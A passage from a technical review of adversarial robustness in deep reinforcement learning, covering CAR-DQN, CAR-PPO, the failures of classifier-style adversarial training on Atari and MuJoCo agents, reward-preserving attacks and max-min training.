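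This is the main theoretical case for natural robustness. If it holds, ordinary training already aims at the right policy, and a fragile network has not got close enough to it. But the proof is nearly immediate once the adversary obeys the restriction, so the case depends on whether real tasks meet it. Li and colleagues call the difference between the ISA-MDP and the SA-MDP negligible in complex environments and say that the ISA-MDP applies wherever the SA-MDP does, but they have not proved claims that strong.

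### How rare the exceptional states are

Li and colleagues derive the ε^d estimate only for a continuous Q\* with a finite number of tied states. That condition almost never holds in two or more dimensions. If one action is best in one region and another is best in a second region, a whole boundary of tied states must separate them. The exceptional volume is then proportional to ε rather than ε^d. In a square with sides of length 1 and a boundary down the middle, a budget of 0.01 makes 2% of the area exceptional, while a single tied point would account for only 0.04%.

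With thousands of dimensions, the volume may be large even when ε is small. Suppose the best action depended on whether the total brightness of a DQN's input was above the middle of its range, and all 28,224 pixel values were random numbers between 0 and 1. The total would typically be about 49 from the middle. An adversary that shifted every pixel by one grey level could move the total by 111, enough to change the best action for about 98% of inputs.

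The premise is most convincing in Atari games, none of which work like this. Two frames that call for different actions usually show a ball or a car in a different place, so some of their pixels differ by far more than one grey level, and an adversary limited to one grey level can hardly ever turn one real frame into another. In MuJoCo, an adversary can turn one real state into another, because a perturbed set of joint angles and velocities is often a state that the robot could really be in, and a budget of 7.5% or 15% of each reading's usual spread is not tiny.

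Volume in the state space is also the wrong measure of the exceptional states' importance, because a policy visits some states more often than others. For example, an agent that balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right does well by keeping the pole close to upright, where the two pushes are about equally good. The exceptional states may therefore make up a small part of the state space but most of the states the agent visits during an episode.

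A mistake near a tie is cheap, however, since the two actions have nearly the same value. Suppose that shifting every reading by at most ε never changes Q\* by more than Lε, for some constant L. An adversary can then trick the ordinary optimal policy into an action whose Q-value is at most 2Lε below the best. Even if it does this at every step, the total loss is limited:

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi^*\circ\nu}(s)\ \le\ \frac{2L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

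So in a smooth enough task, the ordinary optimal policy is nearly robust even if exceptional states are everywhere. Hopper does not seem smooth enough for this guarantee to apply. An ordinary Hopper policy earns about 3 points per step, or a discounted return of about 300 with γ = 0.99. With Hopper's budget of 0.075, the bound on lost return is 15L, which guarantees nothing unless L is below 20. For L to be that low, shifting all eleven readings by their full usual spread would have to change the Q-value by less than 20 points, which is not plausible when the robot is about to fall.

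Jumps are more serious than ties. An action that succeeds on one side of a jump can fail completely on the other, so one wrong choice may decide the episode, as when the ball is about to reach the paddle in Pong. The return can therefore depend on states that occupy almost no volume. Kos and Song attacked only when the agent was close to scoring. Their results suggest how much a few moments can matter, although the attack exploited a network's errors and not a change in the best action.

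### Continuous actions

The existence proof assumes a finite set of actions. With 18 joystick moves, a best action that leads by some margin stays best when the state changes slightly. A robot's best torque has no such margin and usually shifts a little whenever the state does, so two neighbouring states rarely have exactly the same best action. B\*(s) therefore shrinks to little more than s itself, which makes nearly every state exceptional.

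Li and colleagues nevertheless apply the theory to MuJoCo, though they give no existence theorem for continuous actions. They point out that the laws of physics are smooth, so Q\* should be continuous in such tasks. Continuity would rule out jumps, but not a best action that drifts. Contact with the ground and the end of the episode after a fall also make it doubtful that Q\* is continuous everywhere. As further support, they report that policies trained with their method kept high clean returns and lost much less under attack, which would be expected if the two aims were compatible.

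The bound above suggests a better argument. The bound does not require a finite set of actions, and it assumes only that a slightly wrong torque reduces the reward slightly, not that the best torque stays the same. An argument based on it would show that in smooth tasks the ordinary optimum is close to the robust one, with a gap that grows with the perturbation budget. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that the two optima coincide.

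### Average error and largest error

If the policy that is optimal without attacks is also robust, we need to explain why ordinary DQN policies collapse under perturbations of one grey level. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to how training measures error. DQN reduces the average error over the states it samples, and a low average can include large errors in small regions of the state space. The policy seldom enters those regions when it isn't attacked, but an adversary can search for them.

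Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and moving right is the best action everywhere, with a Q-value of 1 against 0 for moving left. One network has learned these values exactly, except in 100 strips, each 0.0001 wide and spaced 0.01 apart, where it assigns moving left a value of 1.5. A second network's estimates are mediocre everywhere, at 0.6 for moving right and 0.4 for moving left.

| | Average error | Largest error | Wrong actions, clean | Wrong actions, budget 0.005 |
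|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with strips | 0.0075 | 1.5 | 1% | 100% |
| Mediocre network | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% | 0% |

The network with strips is over 50 times more accurate on average than the mediocre network, and it picks the wrong action in only 1% of states. Its mean squared error is also lower, 0.011 against 0.16. But no state is more than 0.005 from the middle of a strip, so the adversary can always shift the observation into one. The mediocre network values moving right 0.2 above the alternative in every state, so no perturbation can change its choice.

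Li and colleagues proved the general version in their 2024 paper. There is an MDP in which a learned Q-function can have an arbitrarily small average error and pick wrong actions in only a tiny share of states, yet an adversary can still cause a wrong action from every state. This remains true if the errors are raised to any finite power before averaging. If the largest error is small, however, the vulnerable states in that MDP all lie in a band around the point where the optimal action changes, and the band's width is 2ε plus a small amount for the error.

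Q\* is unknown, so the distance to it cannot be measured during training. Training can only reduce the Bellman error, the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation. The largest error in Q can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) times the largest Bellman error, but no larger. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing that every Q-value is within 0.4 of the truth requires a Bellman error below 0.004 in every state.

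The theory shows that a Q-function can have a low average error and still be fragile, but not that gradient descent tends to find such functions. Li and colleagues (2025) say that their theory mainly concerns the worst case, and they leave the question of how training produces vulnerable networks to future work.

### CAR-DQN

To act on this analysis, Li and colleagues designed a loss that targets large errors, and they called the resulting method the consistent adversarial robust deep Q-network (CAR-DQN). For each stored transition i, with state s_i, action a_i, reward r_i and next state s_i′, it computes the largest error that any allowed observation can cause:

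$$e_i = \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s_i)} \left|\, r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{Q}(s_i',a') - Q(\hat{s},a_i) \right|$$

Here Q̄ is the target network. The target uses the true next state, and only the network's own estimate faces the attack. The loss is a weighted sum of these errors over the batch, with weights

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\,e_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\,e_j/\lambda}}$$

A small λ puts nearly all the weight on the worst transition in the batch, and a very large λ weights them all equally. The main results use λ = 1. The inner maximum was estimated either with PGD, which can miss the worst observation, or with layer-by-layer ranges like those used to certify actions. These ranges overestimate the maximum.

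Each policy began as an ordinary DQN policy trained for 6 million steps. It then trained for another 4.5 million steps while the budget rose gradually from 0 to 1/255. With the layer-by-layer ranges, the policies scored 21.0 in Pong, 33.2 in Freeway, 1,348 in BankHeist and 49,456 in RoadRunner under PGD attacks at the final budget, all within 0.2% of the clean scores. The ordinary DQN policies scored −21, 0, 22 and 0 under the same attack. Clean and attacked returns were also nearly equal during training in all four games.

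This agreement supports the claim that robustness need not reduce clean return when perturbations are limited to one grey level. It doesn't show that the policies are optimal, and the tests did not include learned adversaries such as PA-AD. Certification rates of 0.97 or more in three of the games limit what a stronger attack could do there, but the rate in RoadRunner was only 0.760. Larger budgets also did the most damage in RoadRunner, where the score fell to 28,588 at 3/255. RADIAL-DQN, an earlier defence that penalises overlap between the ranges of different actions, scored 42,162 at the same budget. The versions trained with PGD had a certification rate of zero in every game and failed at smaller budgets. In Pong, the PGD version scored −21 at 5/255, compared with 21 for the version trained with ranges.

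Li and colleagues present a comparison of losses as proof that the largest error is what counts. Put beside their test of different values of λ, it points to a more specific explanation. These are the scores under PGD at 1/255:

| What the loss measures | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error at the true observation, averaged | −21.0 | 0.0 | 27 | 0 |
| Largest error near each observation, averaged (λ = ∞) | 20.7 | 30.9 | 1,316 | 36,760 |
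| Largest error near each observation, worst ones weighted up (λ = 1) | 21.0 | 33.2 | 1,357 | 48,230 |
| Largest error near each observation, worst one only (λ = 0) | 21.0 | 31.5 | 1,289 | 24,540 |

Most of the gain comes from searching for the largest error around each observation. With this search in the loss, a plain average over the batch is enough to train a robust policy. Giving extra weight to the worst transitions helps moderately, but using only the worst one is harmful in RoadRunner, probably because it discards most of the data. The theory requires a small error over the whole state space, but in practice it seems enough to keep the error small near the states the policy visits. In the example with strips, searching around each state would find a nearby strip.

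One result does not fit the paper's explanation. A DQN trained on squared errors, with no search around the observations, scored 21.7 under attack in Freeway and 21.8 without an attack. The clean score is poor for that game, and the policy may have hardly used the screen, which would leave little for an attack to change.

### CAR-PPO

For continuous control, Li and colleagues made a similar change to PPO. Ordinary PPO compares an action's new probability with its old one at the same state. CAR-PPO computes the new probability at a perturbed observation:

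$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\pi(a\,|\,\hat{s})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\,|\,s)}$$

It then puts this ratio into PPO's clipped objective and searches B(s) for the observation that minimizes it. If an action turned out well, the update raises its probability at the nearby observation where the policy is least likely to take it, and if the action turned out badly, the update lowers its probability where the policy is most likely to take it. As in CAR-DQN, the algorithm gives the worst samples more weight, and it adds the result to the ordinary PPO loss.

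The table shows results for the median of 17 policies trained with each method. For CAR-PPO, it uses the version that searches with PGD. "Worst" is the lowest return under the six attacks from random noise to PA-AD.

| Task | PPO, clean | PPO, worst | Best earlier defence, worst | CAR-PPO, clean | CAR-PPO, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 1,286 | 3,711 | 1,652 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 1,064 | 4,755 | 4,303 |
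| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 2,270 | 5,053 | 4,860 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 2,364 | 5,029 | 3,099 |

In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the policies lost less than a tenth of their clean return under the worst attack, which is close to what the theory predicts. In Hopper, they lost more than half. The experiment cannot show whether training failed to find the robust optimum in Hopper or whether no policy can have both a high clean return and a high attacked return at that attack budget.

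The results also depend on λ. The experiments used three values for each task, and the figures in the table come from the value that performed best or nearly best under attack. For Walker2d, the worst-case return was 1,098 with λ = 10, 4,303 with λ = 100 and 1,362 with λ = 1,000. With two of these three values, CAR-PPO would have been only slightly ahead of the best earlier defence. HalfCheetah was less sensitive, and its lowest worst-case return across the three values was 2,991. The theory does not predict the right value of λ, and a user who could not test against strong attacks would have no obvious way to choose it.

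In a December 2025 follow-up paper, Li and colleagues still described reaching the shared optimum in practice as an open problem, because policy-gradient methods such as PPO can converge to policies that are far from optimal.

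## Adversarial training carried over from classifiers: results and causes

CAR-DQN and CAR-PPO apply the attack inside the training loss, while the agent still collects data by acting on true observations. Earlier defences copied the classifier recipe more directly and attacked the agent's observations as it acted. The usual version comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik et al., 2017), which also introduced the critic attack. Training starts from a network that can already do the task. The agent then acts on attacked observations, and DQN or DDPG updates the weights as usual.

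### Results on simulated robots and Atari games

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO policies with the attack running on half or all of the training steps. They tested every policy against random noise, the critic attack, the MAD attack, the RS attack, and a mix of MAD and RS. "Attacked" is a policy's lowest return across these five tests.

| Task | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Half the steps, clean | Half the steps, attacked | All steps, clean | All steps, attacked |
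|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 174 | 42 | 6 | 4 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | −11 | −12 | −113 | −115 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 234 | 98 | 141 | 113 |

Attacking half of the training steps cut the clean return on Hopper by 95%. A return of 6 means the robot fell almost at once. A Walker2d robot that stood still would have earned a higher return than both adversarially trained ones by collecting the bonus for not falling.

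The DQN policies did better without an adversary. Zhang and colleagues attacked the agent's frames with a set probability during training, as Behzadan and Munir had done in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017). They set the probability to one half. The perturbation could change each pixel by at most one grey level, and the test attack was ten steps of PGD.

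| Game | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Half the frames, clean | Half the frames, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 10.1 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,126 | 9 |

In RoadRunner, the adversarially trained policy scored 22,944 on clean frames and 14 under attack. All four agents learned to play but not to resist the attack. In the three games in the table, they played less well than agents given ordinary training, and in BankHeist the defence also lowered the score under attack.

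For DDPG, the main table in the 2020 paper lists the same clean returns, with the same spread between episodes, for the ordinary and half-attacked policies on each of the five tasks. This is almost certainly a copying error, since the full results in the appendix have different numbers, so the table below uses the appendix. In InvertedPendulum, the policy balances a pole on a cart. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, and every return is negative because the reward is a penalty for distance and effort.

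| Task | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Half the steps, clean | Half the steps, attacked | All steps, clean | All steps, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,487 | 142 | 1,522 | 31 | 1,082 | −52 |
| Hopper | 3,302 | 606 | 2,694 | 41 | 973 | 24 |
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 | 39 | 1,000 | 82 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −27.9 | −5.2 | −25.8 | −5.7 | −27.4 |
| Walker2d | 1,870 | 790 | 1,818 | 837 | 462 | 302 |

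Attacking half the steps during training reduced clean return by 18% on Hopper and by little elsewhere, although the main table suggests no reduction. Attacking every step reduced it by about 70% or more on Hopper and Walker2d. Returns under attack did not improve by more than the noise on any task.

### How fair the PPO test was

The PPO figures are the most dramatic but also the least reliable. Training used the PPO version of the critic attack, which shows the agent the allowed observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). Zhang and colleagues point out that V(ŝ) does not measure the harm done by acting on ŝ in the true state.

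Suppose a robot is upright, in a state worth 300, and the adversary can choose between two false observations. The first looks like the start of a fall and has a value of 100, but it triggers an action worth 290 in the true state. The second looks healthy and has a value of 280, but it triggers an action worth 150 in the true state. The attack on V chooses the first, which lowers the robot's expected return by 10. The proper critic attack would choose the second, which lowers it by 150. A policy trained against the attack on V therefore practises against false alarms and rarely encounters the errors that would do the most harm.

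This attack had little effect on some policies that were already trained. The ordinary Walker2d policy scored 4,589 under attack and 4,620 without it, and the ordinary Humanoid policy's score did not drop. But when the same kind of attack ran during training, PPO produced policies that could not walk. Ordinary training can find policies that cope with the attack, so the attack must have disrupted learning rather than made the task impossible. One likely reason is that the attack changes whenever the value function does, so the same true state can come with a different false observation in each new batch.

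Another weakness is that the paper's comparison of PPO policies used 15 or more training runs for ordinary PPO and the paper's own defence, SA-PPO, but not for the adversarially trained versions.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in their 2021 paper, this time reporting the median of 21 policies for each setting. "Attacked" now means the lowest return under six kinds of attack, including the learned adversary.

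| Task | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 636 | 2,755 | 291 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,086 | 4,058 | 733 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −660 | 5,241 | 447 |
| Ant | 5,687 | −872 | 3,469 | −672 |

Clean returns no longer collapsed, although adversarial training still reduced them by between 9% and 39%. The near-zero scores of 2020 evidently came from something in that set-up and are not an inevitable result of the method. Protection remained poor. The defence lowered returns under attack on Hopper and Walker2d, and on Ant the attacked robot still ran backwards. On HalfCheetah, the return under attack rose by about 1,100 points but stayed below a tenth of the clean return. Zhang and colleagues attributed the poor protection to a training attack that was too weak to prepare a policy for stronger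 ones.

The DDPG results suggest that a badly designed or weak attack is only part of the explanation. DDPG learns a Q-function, which its training attack could use to evaluate actions in the true state. Training against the critic attack should also protect a policy from that same attack. On Hopper, the ordinary policy scored 2,504 under the critic attack, the policy attacked on half its training steps scored 1,789, and the policy attacked on every step scored 62. On InvertedPendulum, the corresponding scores were 1,000, 703 and 174. More training against this attack made the policies more vulnerable to it, the opposite of what happens with classifiers.

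### No fixed correct answer

When a trainer perturbs a photograph of a dog, the label is still "dog", and the gradient of the loss still pushes the network towards it. A game frame has no label. The agent learns only what reward followed the action it took, and DQN fills in the rest from its own estimates. If the stored observations include attacked ones, the target for an update becomes

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{Q}(\hat{s}',a')$$

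where ŝ′ is the false version of the next state. The attack has now altered the answer as well as the question. Suppose that it lowers the highest Q-value by δ at every step. The target is then too low by γδ, this error feeds into the target for the step before, and the total error settles at

$$\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma} = 99\,\delta \quad \text{for } \gamma = 0.99$$

Real attacks can change which action the network ranks highest because they shift its value estimates more for some states and actions than for others. An error of the same size everywhere would leave the ranking unchanged.

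CAR-DQN avoids this problem by computing the target from the true next state. Even the version that weights all transitions equally scored 20.7 under attack in Pong, compared with −21 for the adversarially trained DQN policy of Zhang and colleagues at the same budget. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the length of training, but the comparison suggests that where the attack enters the algorithm matters a great deal.

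The attack also needs a label, and it uses the action that the policy currently prefers. This is reasonable for a trained policy, but early in training the preferred action is often poor, so moving the agent away from it does no harm and the agent learns little about real attacks.

Even with a perfect learner, the right response to an attacked observation may not be a single action. Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed this in a small gridworld, where an agent moves one square at a time. A target square is worth +1 and trap squares are worth −1. The adversary can report any of the four neighbouring squares in place of the agent's true position. The researchers computed the best ordinary policy exactly, as a table, which ruled out network error. This policy reached the target without an adversary but repeatedly walked into a trap with one.

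They then held the adversary fixed and solved for the best reply, a policy with eight internal memory states that earned nearly the full reward. This policy can respond differently to the same reported square depending on what it has seen before. The networks in most of these experiments have no memory and map each observation directly to an action or a distribution over actions. Training such a network on attacked observations can teach it a compromise, but not a reply that depends on the past. Image classifiers do not have this problem because the correct label for a photograph does not depend on earlier photographs.

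### Training data that the attack changes

A classifier's training images stay the same however badly it performs, but an agent collects its own data, so an attack on its observations also affects which situations it practises. In the PPO experiments of 2020, the agent collected a batch of 2,048 steps between updates. If a hopping robot stays up, the batch holds two full episodes. If it falls after 20 steps, the batch holds about 100 versions of the same opening, and the robot can't learn from them how to keep hopping at speed.

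Behzadan and Munir varied how much of the training data the adversary perturbed. They trained DQN agents on Pong and Breakout until returns were close to their peak, then attacked each frame with a fixed probability, using FGSM with a budget of 0.004, or about one grey level. At probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, the agents' returns fell and then recovered, but at 0.8 and 1 they did not recover before the experiment ended.

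The agents that recovered played almost as well on clean frames as the originals, and they did better than the originals when FGSM attacked every frame of a test game. Behzadan and Munir attribute the dip to the replay memory. They argue that the agent's random batches at first contain too few attacked frames to learn from, and that the agent recovers once enough of them have accumulated. This would explain why recovery takes time, but not why the agents failed at the highest probabilities, where attacked frames fill the memory fastest. A shortage of successful play in the memory is a more plausible reason for those failures, although the experiment did not test it.

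These results look better than those of Zhang and colleagues with half of the frames attacked. A probability of 0.5 lies between the levels at which the earlier agents recovered and those at which they failed, and ten-step PGD is a stronger test than FGSM. The protection was also partial, since Zhang and colleagues report that the earlier method raised an attacked Pong score from −21 to −5, which is still a loss.

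Attacking fewer frames during training avoids the damage to learning but also gives less protection. *BARReL* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) trained PPO policies on three Atari games and warned that attacking every step might stop an agent from learning altogether, so it used PGD on every tenth frame, with a large budget of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. The clean score hardly changed in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. In Breakout it fell from 166 to 98, although much of that drop could be chance because there were only ten test episodes.

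They then attacked every frame with a budget of 0.05. The Space Invaders policy scored 167, up from 30 with ordinary training, but the Ms. Pac-Man score fell from 504 to 297 and the Breakout score stayed near zero. This budget is far above the usual range for Atari, so the test is weak evidence about smaller attacks.

Another drawback of attacking every step is that the agent never practises with true readings. The DDPG policy trained this way on Walker2d earned a reward of 462 with no adversary and 809 under the critic attack, because it had become used to the perturbation. Adversarially trained classifiers also lose accuracy on clean inputs, but the loss is much milder.

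### Small errors over long episodes

A classifier that gets one image in 1,000 wrong is 99.9% accurate, and each mistake affects a single image. Now suppose that a walking robot has a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each step. Its chance of completing an episode of 1,000 steps is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

To finish 99% of its episodes, the policy would need an error rate of about one in 100,000 steps. Most mistakes are not fatal, and a robot can recover from many of them. But the calculation also treats the steps as independent, and an adversary can time its perturbations so that one mistake makes the next more likely.

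The same calculation may explain why the share of attacked steps matters so much during training. In this example, each attacked step carries a 1% risk of a fall and each clean step carries none.

| Share of steps attacked | Chance of lasting 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| One in ten | 37% |
| Half | 0.7% |
| All | 0.004% |

In a hypothetical example, an agent attacked on one step in ten still sees many complete episodes, but an agent attacked on half its steps sees almost none and loses the data it could have learned from in the later part of an episode. This may help explain why learning can survive a moderate share of attacked steps and fail at a higher one.

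Zhang and colleagues' bound on the damage from an attack, from their 2020 paper, gives a more formal view of how errors build up. Let D be the largest total variation distance between a policy's action distributions at a true state and at an allowed observation, which measures how much probability an attack can move from some actions to others. Let R_max be the largest reward in absolute size. The value lost to the strongest adversary is then at most

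$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D$$

With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, as if each decision were a separate classification, and the factor in front of R_max D is 2. With γ = 0.99, it is 19,802. The horizon appears squared because the agent can go wrong at many steps and each wrong action changes the states it visits afterwards. If an attack could move 1% of the probability, the bound would be 198 R_max, although no policy can collect a discounted return of more than 100 R_max. Actual losses can be far smaller than this worst-case bound, but making a policy's outputs fairly stable, which would be a good result for a classifier, guarantees very little about its return.

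### Attacks that remove the reward signal

When an attack makes a classifier give the wrong answer, the large loss provides a clear correction, but an agent that fails under attack may receive no correction. If attacks in Freeway prevent every crossing, every action leads to the same return of zero, so PPO has no better-than-expected actions to reinforce and DQN trains only on zero rewards. The agent can't learn to resist the attack because it never receives the reward for crossing.

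In some states, an attack may be so strong that no policy could succeed. A classifier faces a similar limit if the perturbation budget is large enough to turn one digit into another, but researchers can usually avoid this by choosing one small budget for the whole dataset. In control, the budget that makes a task unsolvable differs from state to state.

A lost reward signal does not explain every failure. The Freeway agents that were trained with half of their frames attacked scored 25.4 on clean frames, so they had rewards to learn from, yet they gained no robustness. In Walker2d, the ordinary policy scored 4,589 points under the training attack, so success was possible. PPO may still have lost the signal there if its early policies fell over too soon to discover anything better.

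*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, where many neighbouring positions lead to much the same future, the agent can still recover after an adversary removes nearly all the information from an observation. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing virtually impossible.

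If there is another route that is only slightly longer, strong attacks on the approach to the bridge can usefully teach the agent to take it. If the bridge is the only way across, the attacks there have to be weak enough for the agent to be able to recover, or training will fail. A single fixed budget suits neither case well, since it may be too weak to teach the agent anything away from the bridge or strong enough to make the bridge impassable.

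### Reward-preserving attacks

Schott and colleagues' solution is to limit an attack by how much achievable return it leaves. For a state s and action a, let Q\*(s, a) be the best value possible with no attack, and let Q_worst(s, a) be the best value possible against the strongest attack in the budget. An attack ξ is α-reward-preserving if the best policy for dealing with that particular attack can still achieve

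$$Q_{\xi}(s,a) \ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[Q^*(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right]$$

Setting α = 0 allows every attack within the budget, while α = 1 allows only attacks that don't reduce the value the agent can achieve. If an action is worth 100 with no attack and 20 under the worst one, then at α = 0.6 an allowed attack must leave the agent able to achieve at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68.

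The rule limits the attack to a share of the possible damage, so the strength it allows depends on how quickly damage grows with the size of the error. Suppose that on the bridge the worst attack does 100 points of damage, and a sensor error of 0.05 already does 40. With α = 0.6, the attack may do at most 40% of the possible damage, so the error cannot exceed 0.05 there. On open ground, the worst attack might do only 10 points of damage, and an error of 0.25 might be needed to do 4. The adversary can then be five times as strong on open ground as on the bridge. If damage were proportional to the size of the error everywhere, the rule would allow the same strength in every state, just as a smaller fixed budget would.

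The value of α also affects whether the agent learns to avoid danger. Take a bridge route worth 100 with no attack and 0 under the worst attack, and a detour worth 90 and 50. If each attack lowers the value exactly to the limit, the agent faces these choices:

| α | Bridge | Detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 74 | Detour |
| 0.9 | 90 | 86 | Bridge |

Apart from a correction for attacks that fall just short of the limit, the agent switches when the worst-case gain is more than α/(1 − α) times the ordinary-case loss. This threshold is 1.5 at α = 0.6 and 9 at α = 0.9. Here the detour gains 50 in the worst case and loses 10 in the ordinary case, a ratio of 5.

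Schott and colleagues also proved that a large budget can remove this effect. If the worst attack reduces every action in every state to the same minimum value, the limits are the original values rescaled, and the policy that is best without attacks is also best under reward-preserving attacks. The agent can then learn to recover from false observations, but it has no reason to prefer a safer route. The method therefore needs a sensible maximum budget.

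The definition was first tested in a gridworld with known rules, where the goal was worth +1 and certain squares ended the episode with −1. The adversary changed where the agent's moves took it, not what it observed. Ordinary planning found the path to the goal. Robust planning, which assumes the worst move within the budget at every step, was so cautious that it avoided the path and never reached the goal. With α = 0.3, the agent reached the goal while still accounting for possible disturbances. The planning method used to find such solutions isn't guaranteed to find the best one. The example also uses a single map and a budget large enough to cause this problem, so it illustrates excessive caution but doesn't show how common it is.

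### Adaptive attack strength in deep training

A deep network can't compute the best policy for every possible attack, so Schott and colleagues used an approximation. They take the direction of each perturbation from the gradient of a critic, followed back through the actor to the observation, which amounts to a one-step critic attack. To choose the size, they train networks that estimate the return for each possible size. At every step, the algorithm checks 40 sizes between zero and the maximum and finds the largest one whose predicted return stays above the limit. It then draws the size from a distribution in which 99% of values fall below that one. The average perturbation is therefore only about a fifth of the largest allowed size.

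In the deep version, the limit depends on a reference policy, a slowly updated copy of the agent. The copy's returns indicate how well the current agent performs under an attack, but the definition concerns how well the best possible policy could perform. The deep version therefore works like a curriculum that limits the damage to the current agent, but it does not guarantee that the attacked task can be solved.

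Schott and colleagues ran their experiments on HalfCheetah with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm related to DDPG that learns a stochastic policy. They trained each agent for 20 million steps without an attack, then for 30 million more with one. They compared their method with attacks of constant size and with attacks whose size was drawn uniformly at random up to a maximum. They ran each setting with three random seeds and tested the policies at several attack sizes from 0 to 0.2.

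Policies trained on attacks of a constant size withstood attacks of that size but did worse when attacks were much weaker or stronger. Training on random sizes gave protection over a wider range. The reward-preserving method did best overall with α = 0.6, and values from 0.3 to 0.7 all worked well. Under the main attack, its policy had higher returns than the one trained on random sizes at every test size, as well as a higher clean return. In further tests that added random perturbations and a simpler gradient attack, some of the policies trained on a constant size did slightly better at particular sizes but worse with no attack or with stronger ones.

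The specialists gained useful protection even though training against attacks of a constant size is close to the classifier recipe. The agents could already run before the attacks began, the training attack evaluated actions in the true state, and training lasted much longer than the 2 million steps of the DDPG experiments. The test attacks were also weak, since each took a single gradient step and none used a learned adversary like SA-RL.

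The perturbation sizes are also not directly comparable with the usual MuJoCo limits, because they cap the Euclidean length of the change across all readings rather than the change to each reading. A change of length 0.2 spread evenly over HalfCheetah's 17 readings is about 0.05 per reading, compared with the usual limit of 0.15. HalfCheetah episodes also continue after a fall, so an attack cannot cut the agent's experience short by making it fall, as it can in Hopper or Walker2d. Those two tasks would be a harder test of whether adapting the attack's strength can preserve the reward signal.

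## Why training against the strongest adversary settles on weak policies

Reward-preserving attacks limit the adversary where it could make a task unsolvable. Li and colleagues argue in a December 2025 paper, which later appeared at ICLR 2026, that a full-strength adversary also harms training when the task stays solvable. They say a policy that is both good and robust exists, but the adversary changes the training objective so that gradient ascent stops before reaching it.

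### Ordinary and max-min training

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO move a network's weights θ in whatever direction raises an objective. In ordinary training, the objective is the clean return, averaged over the distribution μ₀ of starting states:

$$\max_\theta\ V^{\pi_\theta}(\mu_0)$$

Max-min training replaces it with the return against the strongest adversary, which changes whenever the policy does:

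$$\max_\theta\ \min_\nu\ V^{\pi_\theta\circ\nu}(\mu_0)$$

This is the min-max problem of adversarial training for classifiers, with a return to maximise in place of a loss to minimise.

Neither kind of training is sure to find the highest value. Gradient ascent can stop at any first-order stationary policy, which for an objective J satisfies

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = 0, \qquad \nabla^2_\theta J(\theta) \preceq 0$$

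The first condition means that the surface is level at that point, and the second means that it doesn't curve upwards in any direction. The highest peak meets both conditions, but so does every lower peak.

Li and colleagues tested max-min training by keeping the kind of attack that CAR-PPO uses inside its training loss and removing the ordinary PPO loss that CAR-PPO adds.

They trained 17 policies with each method and ran the four attacks that need less compute on all of them. The other two attacks, SA-RL and PA-AD, use learned adversaries that take much longer to train, so they ran those only on each method's median policy. "Worst" is the lowest return across the six attacks.

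| Task | Ordinary, clean | Max-min, clean | Ordinary, worst | Max-min, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Max-min training does make policies robust, unlike most of the classifier-style training described earlier. On Ant, the max-min policy lost less than 4% of its clean return under the worst attack. But max-min training also cut the clean return itself, by 32% on Hopper, 55% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant.

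On Humanoid, the hardest of these tasks, the max-min policy had a clean return of 551, against 5,227 for ordinary PPO. Humanoid gives a bonus of 5 points for each step without a fall, so the max-min robot fell after roughly 100 steps. Its lowest return under the four attacks that need less compute was 522, which makes it very robust by the relative score, but ordinary PPO still returned 910 under its worst attack.

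One result on Hopper suggests that the max-min policy was far from the best available. Under the critic attack it earned 3,156, about 1.5 times its return without an attack. The attack changed its actions only slightly, so somewhat different behaviour would have earned much more.

### How the adversary cuts off good policies

The strongest adversary can only lower a policy's value. The max-min objective is almost the same as the ordinary one where a policy is robust, but much lower where it is fragile. The ordinary objective is like a hilly landscape with one point for each setting of the weights. Under the strongest adversary, the robust hills keep almost all their height, but the fragile ground between them drops into deep valleys.

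During ordinary training, a poor policy can improve into a good one by passing through policies that are vulnerable to perturbations. Max-min training scores each policy against the strongest adversary, so moving to one of these vulnerable policies lowers the objective. A robust but poor policy that ordinary training would have passed through can then become a local maximum, where gradient ascent stops.

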